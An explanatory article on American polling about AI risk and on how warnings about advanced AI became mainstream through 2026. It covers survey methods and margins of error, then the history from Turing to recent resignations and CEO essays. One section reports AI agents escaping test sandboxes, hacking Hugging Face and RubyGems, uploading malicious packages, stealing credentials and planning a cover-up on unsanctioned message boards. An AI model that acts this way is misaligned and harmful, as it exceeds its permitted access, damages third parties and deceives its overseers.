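# Public opinion on AI risk and how worry about advanced AI became mainstream

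## What do polls about AI risk measure?

Public opinion on AI risk is what the public believes and feels about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. That harm ranges from lost jobs and fraud committed with AI tools to the death of every human being, a possibility called extinction risk. American pollsters have regularly asked the public about AI since 2021. By autumn 2026, the subject had come up in bills in Congress and in the midterm election campaigns.

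Pollsters and journalists use "worry about AI" to mean several different things, and a single percentage can hide which one they mean. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders also spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fears losing work to self-driving trucks. Somebody with that fear and somebody who expects AI systems to slip out of human control could both be among the 64 per cent who answered "too fast".

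### Four worries under one name

The least specific worry that polls measure is a general feeling about AI. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question names no particular harm. The polling firm YouGov gives people a list of feelings about AI and lets them tick as many as they like. In spring 2026, 54 per cent ticked "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical" (YouGov, 2026). The 47 per cent is not directly comparable with the 52 per cent who told Pew in June that they were more concerned than excited, because YouGov's respondents could tick both "concerned" and "curious", while Pew's had to weigh concern against excitement.

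Expected job loss is more definite, though the results depend heavily on whose job the pollster asks about. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent expected the same over the next ten. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that in March 2026 only 30 per cent of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Expecting "fewer jobs" is also a forecast rather than a worry, though presumably few people would welcome that outcome.

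Fear of misuse is fear of what criminals, governments or companies might do with AI. In the September survey behind Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which act without a person directing each step. Respondents who feared both had to choose, so the 33 per cent is not the share of Americans who fear rogue AI. In the same survey, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

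The remaining fear is that AI escapes human control or ends humanity. An AI system could escape control without killing everyone, and poll questions can describe either outcome or something in between. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. People can want that without believing that control is about to fail. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten human survival", describes a less extreme outcome, since humanity can survive a threat.

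### How pollsters choose people

A *probability sample* is one that the pollster draws at random from the population, for instance from a list of addresses or telephone numbers. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. Pew recruits a standing panel and draws the sample for each survey from its members, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). To recruit members, Pew mails letters to a random selection of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90 to 98 per cent of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday in each household to join.

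An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, from which a pollster selects and weights respondents. YouGov uses this method. Pew's panelists also agreed to take part, but Pew first selected their households at random, whereas YouGov's panelists found YouGov themselves. Opt-in samples can be badly unrepresentative for that reason, though random selection doesn't guarantee that the people who end up responding are a random sample either. For Pew's June 2026 survey, 12 per cent of households answered the recruitment survey, 74 per cent of those invited then joined the panel, 40 per cent of the joiners were still active, and 86 per cent of the panelists in the sample responded, for a cumulative response rate of about 3 per cent.

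Pollsters try to correct for the gaps by *weighting*, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on known traits. Pew's list of traits includes age, education, race, religion, party, frequency of internet use and the 2024 vote. Weighting can only correct for the traits a pollster includes. If people who distrust technology refuse surveys more often than others of the same age, education and party, they will still be underrepresented after weighting.

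### The margin of error, worked through

The *margin of error* is the range around a poll figure that random sampling alone would produce, usually at 95 per cent confidence: if a pollster drew many samples in the same way, the range would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, and 1.96 is the number of such distances that takes in 95 per cent of a bell curve. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so that is the value pollsters use for the single figure they publish.

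Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error on a result of 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,488), or about 1.7 percentage points. Pew reports a margin of 1.8 points.

The difference comes from weighting. Suppose a pollster interviews 50 young and 50 old people in a country where three adults in four are old. To match the country, each old respondent has to count as 1.5 people and each young one as half a person. Three-quarters of the result now rests on 50 interviews, so the luck of which 50 old people answered matters more than it would in an evenly weighted sample. Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, which they often approximate as

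design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

In the example, the design effect is 100 × 125 / 10,000, or 1.25. The 100 interviews carry as much information as 80 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 1.25, an increase of about 12 per cent. Pew's weights were unequal for a similar reason. It deliberately sampled extra Asian adults to describe that group more precisely, and then had to give each of them less weight. Its two margins imply a design effect of around 1.2, so the 3,488 interviews carry as much information as roughly 3,000 from a simple random sample.

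Other polls lose more precision. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults, which widens the simple margin of error from 2.7 points to about 3.5. AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,117 adults in May and published a margin of 3.8 points, compared with a simple margin of 2.9. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) surveyed 963 registered voters in July and published a margin of 4.1 points, compared with a simple margin of 3.2.

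Small groups have wide margins of error. The margin was 8.7 points among the 219 people in AP-NORC's May survey who named neither party. Changes between surveys are also less certain than single figures, because both surveys contribute error. If two independent surveys each have a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so a two-point rise could be due to chance. The margin-of-error formula covers only the error from random sampling, and Pew warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce more. Opt-in panels are not randomly drawn, so their published margins depend on the assumption that selection and weighting have made the sample behave like a random one.

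### What the wording does

Pollsters can ask how concerned people are about an outcome (a *concern question*) or how probable they think it is, in words or in per cent (a *likelihood question*). The distinction matters most for extinction, because people can answer "very concerned" whether they think it probable or a remote but terrible possibility. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent came from a concern question. When the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Each figure should be quoted with the question that produced it. The gap between them can't be attributed to the type of question alone, because the polls also differed in date, in population and in how final an outcome they described.

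A *middle option* is an answer between the two sides, such as "equally concerned and excited". Many people choose it when it is offered, as 37 per cent did in Pew's June survey. Gallup and Bentley University's survey of Americans lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52 per cent chose that answer, while 39 per cent chose more harm and 9 per cent more good. Quinnipiac's question about people's day-to-day lives has no middle option, and in September 53 per cent chose more harm and 34 per cent more good. The questions are not identical, but the comparison suggests that a middle option attracts more of the mild optimists than of the pessimists. Comparing the ratio of negative to positive answers between pollsters is therefore unreliable.

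The direction of opinion is more consistent across polls. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five probability surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

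Tracking changes in opinion requires a *repeated question*, which a pollster asks in the same words at several dates. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys give only a snapshot. YouGov's twice-yearly question to working adults about automation is among the few long series. Even in a good series, the wording can change. In November 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. It dropped both the phrase and the definition afterwards, but it reports all the years as one trend.

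The table lists the main American sources. For AP-NORC and Ipsos, it gives the date of a particular survey, not the start of a series.

| Pollster | Country | Method | Start or survey date | Main questions on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | United States | Probability panel, mostly online | November 2021 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life; jobs over 20 years |
| Gallup with Bentley University | United States | Probability panel, online | 2023 | Harm or good; jobs over ten years; trust in businesses |
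| Quinnipiac University Poll | United States | Calls to random telephone numbers | May 2023 (own job) | Harm or good in daily life; own job; human survival |
| YouGov | United States | Opt-in panel, online | January 2021 (automation); 2023 (extinction) | Automation of one's own work; end of the human race |
| AP-NORC | United States | Probability panel | September 2026 | Pace of development; priorities for government |
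| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | United States | Probability panel | October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society |

### When is a worry mainstream?

A worry can be mainstream simply because many people report it. Polls are the right evidence for that, within the limits above.

Worry about AI can also be mainstream because leading figures voice it. By autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, Ortutay and Sanders noted. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on "superintelligent" AI, systems that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. Such statements may work as *elite cues*, signals from a politician, expert or executive that people use to form an opinion. But the evidence here is speeches, bills and open letters, which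 can't show whether the public paid attention to them.

The *salience* of AI risk is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. To measure it, a pollster has to ask people to choose between AI and issues such as prices and health care. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and most voters who thought extinction was likely did not put it there.

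Finally, people may act on the worry, which polls measure least well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. Saying so to an interviewer takes almost no effort, and a voter who means it may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Votes, donations, protests and decisions to stop using a product are better evidence of action, though each may have little to do with AI.

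## How did warnings about advanced AI reach the general public?

### Before ChatGPT

For about sixty years, people who thought machines might escape human control wrote mostly for one another. The mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage. In a 1965 article, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this might happen. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

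Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, repeated the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and said he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a related warning in *Wired* magazine in 2000. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He later gained an online following, made up largely of programmers.

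The idea reached a much larger audience in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. It could therefore destroy humanity without being hostile. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race". Musk and Hawking were famous enough to make headlines, but most people had little experience by which to judge the claim, since the AI they knew was a phone assistant that often failed to recognize what they said.

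Some of the people who took the warning seriously went on to build the technology. Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of developing AI safely, and in 2021 a group of its staff left to start Anthropic. Since then, many of the best-known warnings have come from people with a stake in an AI company. They know the technology well, but their stake gives listeners a reason to ask about their motives.

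### The letter and the sentence of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Users could type a question and get a fluent answer, so many people had already tried an earlier form of the technology when they heard warnings about more powerful AI.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere. No leading laboratory paused. The linguist Emily Bender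 and three co-authors objected that the letter drew attention to hypothetical future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

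On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", to be taken as seriously as threats like nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Because the statement proposed no particular measure, people who disagreed about a pause, regulation or the likelihood of extinction could all sign it. It was a simple story for journalists because the people building AI had signed a warning about extinction.

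American politicians had begun asking questions about AI before the statement appeared. Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models, and Amodei and Bengio testified in July. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

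### A quieter period, then a book

The warnings of 2024 came mainly from people leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling future systems, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left the same month. OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman the previous November, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the departures as a continuation of an internal company dispute. Governments were also shifting their focus away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

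In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a general trade publisher. They argued that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can specify what a system will end up wanting. They also argued that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from people's would have both the reasons and the ability to remove them. The book brought an argument that Yudkowsky had made online for two decades into ordinary bookshops, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

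The Future of Life Institute published another statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and strong public support for it. This was a far larger request than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and this time so did people with no connection to computing, among them the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Each could reach people who would not read an open letter by computer scientists. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

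### What the models did in summer 2026

Warnings about what advanced AI might do continued into 2026. In January, Amodei wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, saying "the world is in peril".

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of their confined environment during a test and connected to the internet. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that developers use to store and share code, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were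 pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident looked worse a month later, when independent researchers brought in by OpenAI published a 91-page report at the end of August. Futrelle (2026) summarises the report in an opinion piece, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. About 1,200 agents had taken part. They planned the break-in, and then a cover-up, on message boards they had built without permission, where they left tens of thousands of messages. (Lichtenberg's article mentions two OpenAI models, which is compatible with this figure because one model can run many agents at once.) Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the episode felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was a personal impression, but Cotra had studied the evidence closely.

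More disclosures followed, and by mid-September Futrelle had counted four outside organisations that Anthropic's agents had hacked and one that Meta's had. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and had reached RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Anthropic attributed its own cases partly to a configuration error, which had connected the models to the internet after testers told them they were in a simulation. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

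Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the economic damage was minimal, but it gave people who warned about AI an investigators' report to point to. Bostrom had needed thought experiments to explain why a machine might pursue a task in ways its makers never intended.

It also led more insiders to speak publicly. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Late that month, Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to give society time to catch up.

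### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

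Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human values and intentions.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment in a superintelligent system. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that his reply made the story "vastly more explosive". Unlike Coxon, who had left Anthropic, Hubinger still worked there and was responsible for part of its alignment work.

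Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation or experiment. Researchers have exchanged such estimates for years, calling them "p(doom)", and among them 10 per cent can simply mean that they are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Most people, however, interpret it as a safety rating. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

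The estimates quoted that week also referred to different time periods and outcomes. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. In 2025, Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios reported Hinton's well-known figure of 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg reported it as the chance of catastrophe.

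Coxon had seen less for himself than the reaction to his post suggested. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He had also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he offered this as evidence that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His post disclosed no specific misconduct, but it was good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believed and of how strongly he believed it himself.

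Coxon's post had more than 70 million views when PBS News Hour covered it on 9 September, and Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, reported over 150 million the following afternoon. Sharma's resignation in February had drawn roughly 1 million views in its first 48 hours, and Leike's in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. AP reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

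Television took the story to people who don't use X. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox on 9 September. On the same day, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." CBS also ran an extended interview with Coxon, and The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, listed *Variety*, *Time* and NBC News among those that had run similar stories. By the weekend, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described the worry as boiling over "around the dinner table". The coverage therefore reached both conservative and liberal audiences. It is harder to say how much heavier the coverage was than in May 2023, because Lichtenberg's comparison with earlier warnings uses views of posts, not counts of articles, broadcasts or searches.

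Coxon's warning travelled much further than others that more senior people had given. Lichtenberg points to data centres, which had barely been a political issue in 2024 but were widely unpopular by early 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already had a grievance against the industry. Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience has no bearing on whether he was right. Both explanations are plausible, but Lichtenberg does not test them. The post may have spread simply because a few large accounts shared it at the right moment.

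### The chief executives respond

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. This is *recursive self-improvement*, the process Good had described in 1965. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The summary on CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* gave only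 the lower end of that range, "as little as six months".

Amodei's plan had three parts:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
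- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He also explained why he was asking for a slowdown now when he thought the idea had "made little sense" in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them during a pause. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument about research is reasonable, though a signatory of the 2023 letter might reply that standards and agreements also take years to negotiate, and that an earlier start would have helped with those.

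*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when three CEOs replied to the essay. Musk reposted it after an hour with the words "Dario is right". He had also signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz found his support startling and described him as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote at half past twelve that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis wrote at seven in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

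Agreeing to "pace" development committed nobody to much. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman expected progress to stay rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be". The most concrete promise, which OpenAI also made, was to give outside evaluators access.

Other executives disagreed publicly. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes their positions as of 16 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, and could do so on its own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. His colleague Mustafa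 Suleyman also wanted to develop AI safely, and worried that Anthropic increased the danger by treating its model Claude too much like a person.

Amodei himself conceded that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised the same objection and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

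### The president and the sceptics

On Sunday 13 September, reporters at President Donald Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI (Erickson and Halpin, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). According to The Times of Israel, he said "we could put guardrails", but that these people were bringing up things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reported his claim that AI would bring "more good than bad".

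Trump went further on Monday, calling himself "the Hoax Buster" on his network, Truth Social, and saying the hoax was that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

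Within three days, Americans had heard the heads of the leading laboratories call for a slowdown and the president call the danger a hoax. Politicians did not divide neatly by party. The Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, and Bernie Sanders, on the left, had agreed with Coxon.

Sceptics had spoken up before the president did. On Thursday 10 September Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet, and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit the harm. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* noted that the department was in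 court with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, so Michael was not a neutral observer. Forlini instead criticised posts like Coxon's for leaving the public anxious without telling people what to do.

A month later, the science writer Philip Ball made the fullest case against the warnings in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He pointed out that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new, and argued that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. In his view, the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He quoted Bender, the linguist who had criticised the 2023 letter, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

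Ball has a point about the probabilities. Skill at training language models does not make anyone a good forecaster of human extinction, and Derbyshire, stunned, did little to question Hinton. Ball's objection is weaker against the summer's incidents. Outside investigators documented the largest of them in detail, so the evidence does not depend on Coxon's or Hubinger's authority.

### Anthropic's training delay

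On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Many people had taken a different message from Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate, but the estimate is compatible with Amodei's argument because an estimate of the risk can take into account how developers are likely to behave.

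Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and secure its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

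Sacks had dared the companies in September to slow down on their own, and this at least partly met his challenge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

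## Has overall concern about AI grown since 2021?

It has, but in the longest series nearly all of the growth came within eight months. Among the main American pollsters, only Pew had a repeated question about AI in general before ChatGPT, so a comparison with 2021 depends on Pew's figures. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked its question about concern and excitement once a year:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
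|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise since 2021 came between December 2022 and August 2023. Sampling error can't explain the jump. Even if both surveys had margins of error of 3 points, much wider than the 1.8 Pew published for 2026, the margin on the change would be only 4.2 points. ChatGPT's spread and the extinction warnings of spring 2023 both fell within those months, so the dates alone can't show which of them mattered.

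Over the same months, the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell 10 points, and the share who felt more excited fell 5. Pew's totals show only net changes, but the simplest reading is that many people with mixed feelings became mainly worried, and a smaller number went from excitement to worry.

A change of wording doesn't explain the jump either. Pew's 2021 definition described programs that learn "tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, which makes AI sound fairly harmless. Pew had already dropped that definition by December 2022, when concern was 38 per cent, one point above the 2021 figure. The new wording does make the comparison between 2021 and 2022 less certain. For example, it could have caused some of the fall in "more excited" from 18 to 15 per cent, or hidden a small change in concern.

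The concerned share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023. In a chart heading in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew Research Center states that Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time". That is true of 2021 to 2026 as a whole, but it could suggest a steady climb. Pew adds in the same article that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept rising.

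### Is 52 per cent really higher than 50?

Pew's concerned share rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026. The margin for 2026 was 1.8 points. If *m* is the margin for 2025, and the two samples are independent, then

margin on the change = √(1.8² + m²)

A two-point rise exceeds that margin only if *m* is below √(2² − 1.8²), or about 0.87 points. For a margin that small, Pew would have needed a simple random sample of about 12,700 people, or a larger sample if weighting reduced its precision. It surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of the same panel that February, but it had only 5,119 respondents. If the 2025 margin was also about 1.8 points, the margin on the change is 2.5, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of half a point to a rise of 4.5. The published figures therefore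 give no good reason to think that concern rose in that year.

Rounding adds some uncertainty, since the unrounded difference could be anywhere from one to three points. Some members of Pew's panel may also have answered in both years. Because people's answers tend to be stable, this overlap would make the estimate of change more precise than the formula implies.

Figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center show how much surveying the same people twice can reduce the uncertainty in a measured change. Of the 1,320 adults it surveyed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also answered in February and March. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the change was −7.2 to +2.4 points when Annenberg treated the two samples as independent, and about a quarter narrower, −5.1 to +2.3, when it followed the same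 individuals. If Pew's samples overlapped as much, its margin of 2.5 points would shrink to about 2, and its two-point rise would be of borderline statistical significance at best.

Annenberg's result is also evidence that general opinion was fairly stable in the first half of 2026. The same people did change their minds on a more specific issue, with opposition to new data centres in their area rising by almost 12 points between the two surveys.

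### Other pollsters found more movement

In Gallup and Bentley University's survey, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in May 2023 to 31 per cent in May 2025, while the share who said it does equal amounts of each rose from 50 to 57 per cent, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). In May 2026, "more harm" rose back to 39 per cent and "equal" fell to 52 per cent, which Gallup describes as a cooling after "two years of improving attitudes".

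The nine-point fall and the eight-point rise are both too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 40 per cent in 2023 and 39 in 2026 is small enough to be. Bentley University and Gallup (2023) interviewed 5,458 adults and published a margin of 1.8 points. The 2025 and 2026 surveys had just over 3,000 respondents each, so their margins are about 2.4 points if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in 2023. The margin on a change between any two of these surveys is then roughly 3 to 3.5 points.

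The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger shift within a year. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The share who expected more good fell from 38 to 34 per cent, and the share without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds rather than changing sides. In September, Quinnipiac put "more harm" at 53 per cent, which it called "little changed".

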